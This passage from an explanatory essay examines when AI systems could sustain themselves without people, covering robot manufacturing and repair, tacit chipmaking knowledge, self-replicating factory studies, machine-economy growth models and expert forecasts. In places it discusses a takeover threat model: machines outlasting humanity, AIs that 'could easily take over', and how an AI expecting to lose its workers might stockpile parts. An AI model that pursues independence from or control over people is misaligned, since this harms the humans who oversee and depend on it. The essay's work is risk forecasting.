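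Denain and Rivière think suppliers can expand because reducers don't require the extreme precision of computer chips. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume that people run the factories, and don't consider robots that build robots. The estimate also depends on robots becoming useful enough by 2027 to cause the surge, which Brooks would call fantasy.

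### What wear does to the numbers

If manufacturers make 2 million robots in 2031, a figure within the lower range, and output doubles every year after that, the number at work will depend on how long each robot lasts.

| Year | Made that year | Made since the start of 2031 | At work at year's end if each lasts two years | At work if each lasts one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 40,000 |
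| 2032 | 4 million | 6 million | 6 million | 80,000 |
| 2033 | 8 million | 14 million | 12 million | 150,000 |
| 2034 | 16 million | 30 million | 24 million | 310,000 |
| 2035 | 32 million | 62 million | 48 million | 620,000 |
| 2036 | 64 million | 126 million | 96 million | 1.2 million |

The last column assumes that robots last only a week, so it divides each year's output by 52. If robots last two years instead, the same factories support a workforce 78 times as large. Closing that gap by increasing production alone would take more than six further doublings of output.

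Lee's example is a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Nobody would throw away a robot that a new motor could fix, so the important questions are how much each repair costs and who does it. Suppose all 96 million robots broke down once a week, and each repair took one new part and four hours of work. They would need about 5 billion parts a year and 9.6 million people working 40 hours a week on repairs. If the robots could do the repairs themselves, the work would take only 2.4% of their time, but they would need good enough hands to replace an elbow motor.

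Whether anyone would buy the robots also depends on how often they need repairs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that failed after one week would save only about $5,000 in wages, or half that if it had to spend half its time charging. Robots would not have to be profitable after humans were gone, but companies would probably never have built so many of them unless they had been profitable before then.

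It is uncertain how many robots would be enough. Cotra imagines millions doing the physical work of a reasonably sized AI civilisation. Lee says that if the AI needed only a thousand robots, it could keep replacing them even if they broke down every week. He estimates that replacing people throughout the economy would take 100 million or more, and the number of durable robots in the table nearly reaches 100 million by the end of 2036.

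That is nine years after the surge in demand, just below Lee's range of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use. So he and Cotra need not disagree much about manufacturing, but they do disagree about when a durable and capable prototype will exist. If one appeared in 2027, the calculation would fit Cotra's ten years. If Brooks is right that even minimal dexterity won't be profitable before about 2036, the same nine years would end in the mid-2040s at the earliest, close to the twenty years that Lee considers the shortest plausible timeline.

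Cotra thinks AI might also avoid this route, because very intelligent systems could direct laboratory research toward small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that enough clever AI would probably think of something, but suspects that it could take decades to develop. Nobody has built such machines, so the record of robotics can't settle this.

### Relearning how to make chips

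Even very dexterous robots would need to know how to run a chip factory. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

The problem is tacit knowledge. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after particular machines, and know that one of them needs certain settings to prevent a certain fault. They may never have written this down, either because nobody asked or because they couldn't fully explain how they recognise the fault. A textbook explains how the process works in general, so it can't replace somebody who has spent years with one machine.

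Cotra replies that AI systems would already have learned the work before people disappeared, because companies would have found it profitable to train them on it. She also argues that future systems may be able to relearn it by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable the training would be. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines. Replacing those people would save their wages but might not make the factory much faster. Clara Collier and Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply, and efforts to make chips in America have run short of trained workers. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suggested that the main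 obstacle might be the difficulty of moving tacit knowledge to America. In that case, the knowledge companies most want to automate would also be the hardest to obtain.

Cotra's first reply is strong for the chip factories but weaker further up the supply chain, where Collier suspected there would be less money in training an AI on the quirks of each supplier's machines. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, so her first reply depends partly on her second.

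There is little evidence for the second reply so far. Astra's ability to copy simple techniques from demonstrations supports it slightly, though somebody who already knows the technique has to demonstrate it. As evidence against it, Epoch AI had models play a board game 30 times, with notes, and they did not get better at it. Trial and error is also slower in a factory than in a game, because a chip goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months, and a fault may show up long after the step that caused it.

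This would mostly delay economic displacement rather than prevent it, because companies could keep paying the experts until the machines had learned enough. In a physical replacement, the AI would face a deadline, because the chips that run AI models last about five to seven years. If the last experts died before the machines had learned their work, the AI would have to relearn it while its hardware was wearing out. It might have time for two years of trial and error, but not for the decades that Lee fears, unless it had stored a very large number of spare chips.

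## Calculations of how fast a machine economy could reproduce itself

To keep running without people, machines would have to make much more than chips. A chip factory needs pumps, lenses, purified gases and a power supply, and the factories that make those things need steel, bearings and more machines. A system's *closure* is the share of its own parts, materials and upkeep that it can supply. In 1980, engineers working for NASA tried to design a factory with complete closure. More recently, researchers have tried to calculate how fast a whole economy could grow once machines did all the work.

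### A factory on the Moon

In 1979 a group of NASA advisers considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. An ordinary factory of that size would have taken 6,000 years, but one that also built copies of itself would have taken less than 20, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The next summer, NASA brought scientists and engineers to the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks to study automation in space. The organisers meant to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted on including it, and four of the participants formed a separate team to study it.

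NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that lands on the Moon and spends a year unpacking itself. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig up more soil around the edge and carry it to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. One department turns these into parts, and another assembles the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells powers the factory, and a computer at the centre controls it. The finished seed is a disc 120 metres across, which grows outward by adding its own products to its edge.

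The team assumed that the seed would make 100 tons of its own components in each working year, so its capacity would double every year. After ten working years, one of them spent on setting up, the factory would be equivalent to 512 seeds and would make 51,200 tons a year. The report's more striking figure of about a million tons a year comes from a more favourable assumption. If all the existing machines work together on one copy at a time, each copy starts to help sooner, and capacity grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of twofold. (The team's table counts two calendar years for each working year.)

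These figures are poor evidence about speed, because the team chose the one-year copying time as a trial value rather than deriving it from the design. The team estimated that the chemical plant alone would have a mass of 15 to 76 tons, and called its numbers "only crude estimates". The study is much more useful as an account of what a factory would have to do to copy itself.

### The missing few per cent

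NASA's team divided closure into matter, energy and information. The factory must be able to make all of its parts, power itself and control the work. It must also make enough of each part and make them fast enough, and it could fail on speed alone.

Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves had put the achievable closure at 90% to 96% by weight. Engineers called the remainder, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, "vitamin parts" because the factory would need small amounts of them but could not make them. These parts weigh little, so sending them from Earth would be fairly cheap. But measuring closure by weight makes the factory look more independent than it is, because the chips might be a tiny part of its mass and still require the longest supply chain.

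The need for vitamins, the parts a factory must import because it cannot make them, grows with the factory. If each 100-ton copy requires 5 tons of them, growing from one seed to 512 takes about 2,550 tons, more than 25 times the original cargo. If the shipments stopped, the factory would stop making complete copies when it ran out of bearings, even though it could still make the other 95% of each copy.

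To close the gap, the team proposed listing every part that the factory could not make, adding machines to make those parts, and then listing the parts of the new machines. The list ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part, and even then it may be very long. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part will end up with 2,000 if each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds, and with 20,000 if each requires 0.95. The team pointed out that industry on Earth already makes every kind of machine it uses, though with human workers. Nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

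The team estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element it needed, and the results show why the last few per cent are so hard to achieve.

| Materials in the factory | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of product |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average American use of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

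In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90% closure. A factory can therefore get most of its materials from relatively little soil, but has to process far more to get the rest. Alternatively, it could build worse machines out of fewer, more common elements. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who wrote up the same design, thought it might be more economical to settle for 90% to 95% closure and import the remainder. That is sensible for a space agency or a company, but machines that had outlived humanity would have nobody to import from.

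NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the project. It would have started with a robot arm assembling a copy of itself from ready-made parts and ended with a factory that worked from ore. The design required a computer that could run the factory and respond to emergencies, and the team thought foreseeable technology could provide one. More than forty years later, people who calculate the growth of machine economies still have to assume that such a system is available.

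### How fast equipment can make equipment

Binder, who argues that robot bodies are already good enough for much physical work, openly assumes that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He says nobody knows whether this will happen in 2030 or 2050. He asks how fast physical production could grow afterwards, even if nobody invented anything else.

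A country can't grow very fast today by building more factories, because it would lack the workers to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If machines did all the work, the economy could build its own workforce, and its growth would depend on how quickly its equipment could produce more equipment.

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a machine economy could reproduce itself. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment that industries own. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's series of technical posts, gives the mathematics and uses 398 industries.

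Suppose that every industry grows at the same rate and that nobody consumes anything. Then

x = Ax + (g + δ)Bx

- *x* is a list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- *A* is a table of the goods that production uses up, such as the dollars' worth of steel in each dollar's worth of cars.
- *B* is a table of the buildings and equipment that each industry must own for each dollar of yearly output.
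- *δ* is the share of buildings and equipment that wears out in a year.
- *g* is the yearly growth rate.

Total output, *x*, has three uses. *Ax* goes into other products, *δBx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is new equipment for expansion. John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth rate that such an economy can sustain, along with the one mix of industries that can sustain it. (Binder gives each type of equipment its own rate of wear. The single *δ* here is a simplification.)

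An economy with only one good, "machines", is easier to follow. Let *a* be the share of output that production uses up, *k* the stock of machines needed per unit of yearly output, and *s* the share of the remaining output that the economy reinvests. The machines it reinvests, s(1 − a), have to cover both growth and wear, which come to (g + δ)k. Therefore

g = s(1 − a)/k − δ

For example, if *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and *δ* = 0.08, an economy that reinvests everything (*s* = 1) has a growth rate *g* of 0.5/0.6 − 0.08, or about 0.75 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by *g*, which is 0.92 years, or about 11 months. If the economy reinvests only half, *g* falls to 0.34 and output doubles in about 25 months. Binder's full calculation gives 20 months for that case.

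Physical replacement would require much less than this. Machines that only had to outlast humanity would need a growth rate of zero or more. With the other values unchanged and everything reinvested, *k* could rise to 6.25, more than ten times its original value, before the economy began to shrink. Slow and clumsy robots might therefore be good enough to keep a machine economy going, although no company would choose them over human workers.

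Robots that kept breaking would be a more serious problem. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, but that assumes durable robots. If robots lasted a week, as in Lee's example, and had to be replaced entirely, replacing them would take at least four-fifths of the economy's output. An economy that used up half its output as materials wouldn't have enough left to replace them, so Lee is right to emphasize repairs.

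### What slows the growth down

Binder starts with free labour and then adds the things that would slow growth. These are his results, converted into doubling times.

| Added at each step | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months |
| Harder mining and more expensive energy | 16 months | 12 months |
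| Average delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 18 months | 14 months |
| Consumption by people | 36 months | 26 months |

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because steel in a half-built factory can't help make more steel. Even with these delays, output doubles in under two years.

Binder understates the effect of higher costs when he says in his essay that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. With plants running as they do today, making robots ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Growth would still be far faster than anything in history.

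Energy is a harder problem. Quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder finds that, with plants running day and night, a fully electric economy powered by solar panels and four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months, not counting construction delays. Doubling would take 11 months without the switch from fossil fuels. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

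A slow energy industry would limit how fast the rest of the economy could grow, as Binder explains in the fourth post of the series. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. The industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the whole economy can keep growing. But a machine economy that only had to maintain itself could work with a slow energy industry, because it would not need to double its power supply every year or two.

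Another reader thought that making the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder doubted it, because chips are only a small part of the equipment an economy needs. He admitted that he had not looked into this in detail and his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

The reader's objection seems stronger than Binder's reply. An input-output table records what chip factories buy but not their engineers' tacit knowledge, and it assumes that anyone who buys twice the inputs gets twice the output. Binder can answer that an AGI would have this knowledge because it can do everything people can, but that only moves the difficulty into his starting assumption.

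One commenter asked why people would want an economy that doubled so fast, and who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that governments could use any amount of output in an arms race. Binder also expects countries and companies to reinvest heavily to keep up with their rivals. This seems plausible for countries that fear one another. People could still choose slower growth, since the calculation gives only the fastest possible rate, but an economy of machines without people would not need customers.

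### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. To reach that mix, machinery would have to grow from about 1% of American output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Some existing businesses, such as clothes shops, can't switch to producing machinery such as excavators.

In the second post of the series, Binder imagines investors putting a fixed share of national output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If *Y* is national output, *f* is the share that investors put in each year, and *t* is the number of years since they began, the sector's equipment is worth

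K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

If *g* is 0.6 (doubling every 14 months) and *f* is 1%, the sector needs almost seven years to accumulate equipment worth a year's national output. If investors put in 5% instead, it needs a little over four years. Investing five times as much saves less than three years because most of the equipment comes from the sector's own growth.

Binder expects today's whole economy to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and then two to double again, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery. More people might work in factories during the boom than before, so economic displacement could begin with a shortage of workers, even after AGI.

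The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automating research. Automating research alone might not have this effect. So the physical economy could grow very fast even if the research feedback loop inside AI companies turned out to be weak, provided that AI still became good enough to do all the physical work.

### Three stages of expansion

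Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a three-stage expansion that could begin before robots can do everything. First, AI systems direct human workers. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build things much faster than large ones can, just as bacteria multiply faster than animals.

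Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, so good instructions might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better organisation might triple it. Output might double again if large numbers of office workers switched to manual work. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10.

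A tenfold rise is probably too high an estimate. The best firms presumably have some of the best workers, so the first two gains overlap. More workers also need more machines. Binder's growth rates imply that running every American plant nonstop would roughly double the output of existing equipment, so much of a tenfold rise would have to come from new factories or better processes. A smaller gain could still be enormous, and this stage needs no advance in robotics. Cotra described this arrangement to Lee, with an AI directing people through earpieces.

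For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year. They reach this figure in two ways:

1. American manufacturing produces about half as much value in a year as its equipment and buildings are worth, which suggests that they could reproduce themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times as fast.
2. A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and is twice as productive as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would lengthen this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour might then halve it.

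Davidson and Hadshar trust the second method less. The first is close to the one-good formula, and they credit Binder and a colleague with bringing it to their attention. Davidson also commented on Binder's work, so the two teams did not independently reach their shared view that output could double in about a year. The most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was high, and people built all of those. An appendix to the note concludes more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

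After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and if robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the Earth has enough sunlight for about a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have built so far. If costs kept falling at the same rate until that limit, the doubling time would shrink a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. They treat days or weeks as a more reasonable limit, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

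The result depends heavily on the rate of learning. In some energy and farming industries, costs have halved only after ten doublings of production. At that rate, the doubling time would shrink about eightfold, to a month and a half. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data for robots, and there is no evidence from any industry about a billionfold expansion. They also point out that if robots got cheaper quickly but factories or power plants did not, the slower improvement would hold back the rest.

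They are also optimistic about energy, assuming that a robot could run on 100 watts, as a human body does, while Binder assumes 1,000. This matters less than the rate of learning, since using Binder's figure would only reduce the billionfold expansion to a hundred-millionfold one.

### A year or a century

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher, considered 21 technologies that AI systems would need to maintain themselves. His results suggest that it could be more than 100 years before AI systems can manage their hardware without human help, which seems to contradict all of the calculations above.

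Much of the contradiction arises because the calculations start at different stages. Yamakawa asks how long it will take to develop machines that can maintain themselves. Binder, Davidson and Hadshar assume AI that can already do human work and ask how fast the machines could then multiply. If Yamakawa and Binder were both right, machines would depend on people for another century and could then double their output every year or so.

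Yamakawa's figure is weak evidence, however, because it depends on a language model's scores for how difficult each technology is. The model bases its scores on what people have written, which may be out of date or wrong, and it has no measurements of machines that nobody has built. Turning a score into a number of years also requires an assumption about how fast research will go, which is much of what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

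Asking the model many times would reduce the random variation in its answers, but would not correct an error it made every time. The 21 scores are also not independent opinions, because they all come from one model. If the machines needed all of the technologies, the slowest to develop would determine the date, so a single bad score could move the result by decades. Researchers could test the method on technologies with known development times, but the model would probably have read the answers.

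The growth calculations don't give a date for AGI, so discounting Yamakawa's figure of a century doesn't make the date any earlier. If AGI arrived in 2030 and could soon operate robots as well as people do, Binder's few years of expansion would fit within the ten years Cotra allows. If it arrived in 2050, the same expansion would happen in the 2050s. Binder observes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He concedes that they may be right, and that this is a question about technology rather than economics.

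### The last task in twenty

Binder thinks that if machines learned most jobs but not quite all of them, growth would slow only a little, because people who lost their jobs could do the remaining work. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

If 100 people divide their time equally among 20 tasks, each task gets the labour of five people. Once machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 100 people can work on the last one, which then gets 20 times as much labour. That allows output to grow twentyfold, which takes a little over four years at one doubling a year. Binder expects that machines would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

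This works only if the other 95 people can do the last task. They could soon learn to carry boxes. But if the task is to find a fault in a chipmaking machine, only five people know how, and growth will depend on how fast they can train others. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that "weak links" of this kind would limit explosive growth, though they call their results very preliminary.

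A machine economy with no people left would have nobody to do the last task that machines could not. If that task was essential, everything that depended on it would eventually stop, so the economy could not outlive humanity even if it were 20 times as large as today's. By Cotra's measure, such an economy would not have reached even adequacy, because removing the people would eliminate all of its output.

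Stockpiles would delay the collapse, but fast growth would use them up sooner. A supply of bearings that would last ten years at a constant rate of use would last only three if the economy doubled every year. An AI that expected to lose its human workers would do better to stop growing and save its parts.

If people still had to do Lee's 1% of physical work, production could grow a hundredfold before the need for human labor limited it. That would take between six and seven years at one doubling a year. Binder could therefore be right about explosive growth even if machines had not fully replaced people and, as Lee argued, someone still had to go into the crawl space to connect the cable.

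## Expert forecasts and their record

Binder does not say when the AI assumed in his calculation will arrive, but many others have given dates. Most are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by that date. The medians range from 2028 to 2098, partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events.

### From coding to self-sufficiency

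The least demanding event is the arrival of an *automated coder*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says this happens when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The company might still need people to decide what to build. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

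They used to extrapolate METR's time horizons, but they could not tell which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to start from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and to assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* today, an automated coder would provide an uplift of *U*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *D* years, the wait in years is

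D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo puts *u*, an estimate of how much AI helps programmers now, at 2 and treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 would add 4.6 doublings to the wait, while starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would remove 1.6. So even a forecast about programming, where data are fairly plentiful, depends heavily on this uncertain estimate.

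In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about human-level AI, meaning AI that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it was not trained for. Of these researchers, 22.3% said it already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

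Other forecasters set a higher bar. In July 2026, the median forecast among users of the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a demanding conversational test and assemble a complicated model car. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median was 2050, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave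 2047.

Unlike these events, Cotra's milestones for AI production and her definition of self-sufficient AI would require machines to run a mine. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives her median forecasts and his own for parity in research and in production.

| Event, from least to most independence required | Forecaster | Median |
|---|---|---|
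| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | mid-2028, or slightly earlier |
| Parity in AI research | Cotra; Greenblatt | early 2030; early 2031 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | October 2032 |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander | 2034 |
| AI better than leading professionals at all mainly non-physical work | Experts; superforecasters | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) |
| Parity in AI production | Cotra; Greenblatt | mid-2032; late 2034 |
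| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2042 |
| All occupations automatable | The same researchers | 2098 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra; Lee | by 2036; about 2076 |

Forecasters who date several of these events put the more demanding ones later, but that pattern doesn't hold across the table as a whole. Cotra expects machines to matter more than people in making chips and power plants by 2032, whereas the Institute's experts don't expect AI to outperform leading professionals at office work until 2050. Planned Obsolescence notes that when a median forecast is only a few years away, a different definition can easily double or triple the time remaining. But differences in definition can't explain why Cotra's date for the more demanding event is the earlier one.

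### Tasks and occupations

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. It also asked when all occupations would be automatable, and the median answer was 2116, as reported in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

The researchers expected machines to be able to do every task 69 years before they could do every occupation. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

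The newest survey, for which AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, also shows a gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The median was 2042 for every task and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap has shrunk to 56 years, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know why it is still so large, though differences in the definitions and wording may contribute.

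Slow adoption can't explain the gap between the two forecasts, because both questions concern what machines will be able to do, not what employers will buy. Jobs that many people would want a human to do, such as priest or juror, can't explain it either, because those jobs also consist of tasks.

A more likely explanation is that the two words bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests something like the problems METR gives its agents, which have instructions and an end. "Occupation" suggests the work of a nurse or a plumber, who has to notice what needs doing, deal with other people and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Respondents may also have tried to think of the last job machines would learn and given a date for that one. If so, they had different degrees of autonomy in mind for the two questions, and 2098 is the more relevant date for full economic displacement. But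 they might instead have underestimated how quickly machines that could do every task would take over whole jobs, in which case 2042 is the better estimate.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. A survey can ask how likely an event is by a certain year, or by which year it will be 50% likely. Both formats should reveal the same belief, but AI Futures Project describes the difference in the 2023 answers as huge. Many respondents seem to have had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked.

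This makes the survey of little use for deciding between Cotra and Lee. Lee's median of about 2076 is 34 years later than the survey's date for every task and 22 years earlier than its date for all occupations, so the same set of answers can be used to argue that his forecast is too late or too early.

The sample has weaknesses too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. The answers also predate GPT-5 and later models.

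People inside the AI companies expect much faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. 91% of staff and 39% of the public thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. The staff know the newest systems better than almost anybody, but many of them presumably joined because they already expected rapid progress, and they have a financial interest in it. Their jobs also involve a lot of software, where AI is strongest, so their forecast about their own work is much less informative about mines or hospitals.

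Among both staff and other workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength in the two groups. This suggests that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

Nobody in these surveys gave a date for loss of control. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and about a quarter of respondents said at least 25%. The question combines two outcomes that require very different amounts of physical independence, so someone who expects people to run the power stations for another century could still give a high answer.

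### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra forecast in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient population of AI systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, the machines could probably continue to survive and grow for centuries.

In the debate, Lee said the earliest arrival of self-sufficient AI that sounded plausible to him was twenty years away. He gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving by then and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving, with a median estimate of fifty years. He described this as a strong intuition from writing about robots and self-driving cars, which always took longer than people expected.

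Cotra and Lee agree about more than these numbers suggest. As Cotra recalled during the debate, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expected it to lack enough physical bodies.

Her forecast, by contrast, assumes that companies will automate the physical work at the same time as the software, and that AI will become much more intelligent overall. Of the dates below for her six milestones, only the two parity dates are medians she stated. The rest follow from the order and intervals she describes.

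| | Adequacy | Parity | Supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | by about 2028 | early 2030 | within a year of parity |
| AI production | before mid-2032 | mid-2032 | after mid-2032 |

The sequence depends on the research loop, which Cotra expects to produce systems that learn physical skills quickly. If the loop is weak, everything in the second row would happen later.

Once production reached supremacy, people would hinder any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge, such as mining ore or launching something into space. Planned Obsolescence places this milestone well beyond bare self-sufficiency. Countries would depend on fully automated armed forces, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Because they could also take over while people still did physical work, the date forecast for supremacy is closer to a latest date for active loss of control than to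 a prediction of when it would happen.

The typical wait between AI milestones is shorter than the gap between their median forecast dates, so, as Greenblatt explains, the two and a half years between Cotra's parity dates are not her estimate of how long the second step would take. Suppose that each of two consecutive steps independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median date for finishing the first is year 1. Both steps take one year only 36% of the time, so the median date for finishing the second is year 11. The medians are ten years apart, although the second step will probably take one year. AI forecasts have similarly long tails because many things could cause a long delay.

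Greenblatt's own date for parity in production is late 2034. His definition of parity also requires AI to match people's contribution to winning wars. His forecast accounts for ordinary regulation but mostly leaves out aggressive government attempts to slow AI down.

The outcome in 2036 could support Cotra's forecast more strongly than Lee's. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more than 50% likely to exist by then, while Lee thought it was less than 10% likely. If it does exist, the evidence would favor her view by at least five to one. If it doesn't, the evidence would favor his by only about two to one, because he gave that outcome more than 90% and she gave it a little under 50%.

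### What would change their minds

Clara Collier asked what each of them would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wanted to know why robots don't have good hands. If somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the problem would be cost, which usually falls with experience, but it would be more serious if nobody could build one at any price. She also wanted to see graphs of how robot hands were improving and how fast companies were making humanoids. Google DeepMind had shown robots that could cope with small disturbances, and she expected the software controlling such robots to get noticeably better within a couple of years. If it stagnated completely, she would move her dates for the robot route later.

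That would not affect the other route she takes seriously, in which superintelligent systems invent tiny self-copying machines. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. It has no obvious early signs, so an observer could see years of disappointing progress in robotics without learning much about whether it will happen.

Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities and, above all, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He thinks strength in one of these can partly make up for weakness in another, so a boom in cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands would still be evidence against his forecast.

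Cotra and Lee disagree about whether specialised machines would be evidence for her view. Cotra would count automation of chip factories, mines or power plants by any kind of robot in her favour, and would think progress was slow if she didn't see it. Lee expects plenty of specialised automation even if he is right. A robot bolted to the floor may do 95% or 99% of a job while a person carries parts to it and repairs it, and companies could expand production this way for decades. He would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. If humanoids replaced more and more workers entirely, he could imagine the automated share of work reaching 100% after a decade or so.

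So a highly automated chip factory in 2029 could leave both of them more confident. To settle the matter, someone would have to count the jobs that still required a person and check whether that number was falling toward zero.

Robot software improved in 2026, so Cotra's condition for moving her dates later has not been met. Lee's condition is harder to judge, because production of humanoid robots has grown very quickly but few of them do useful work.

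### Too early and too late

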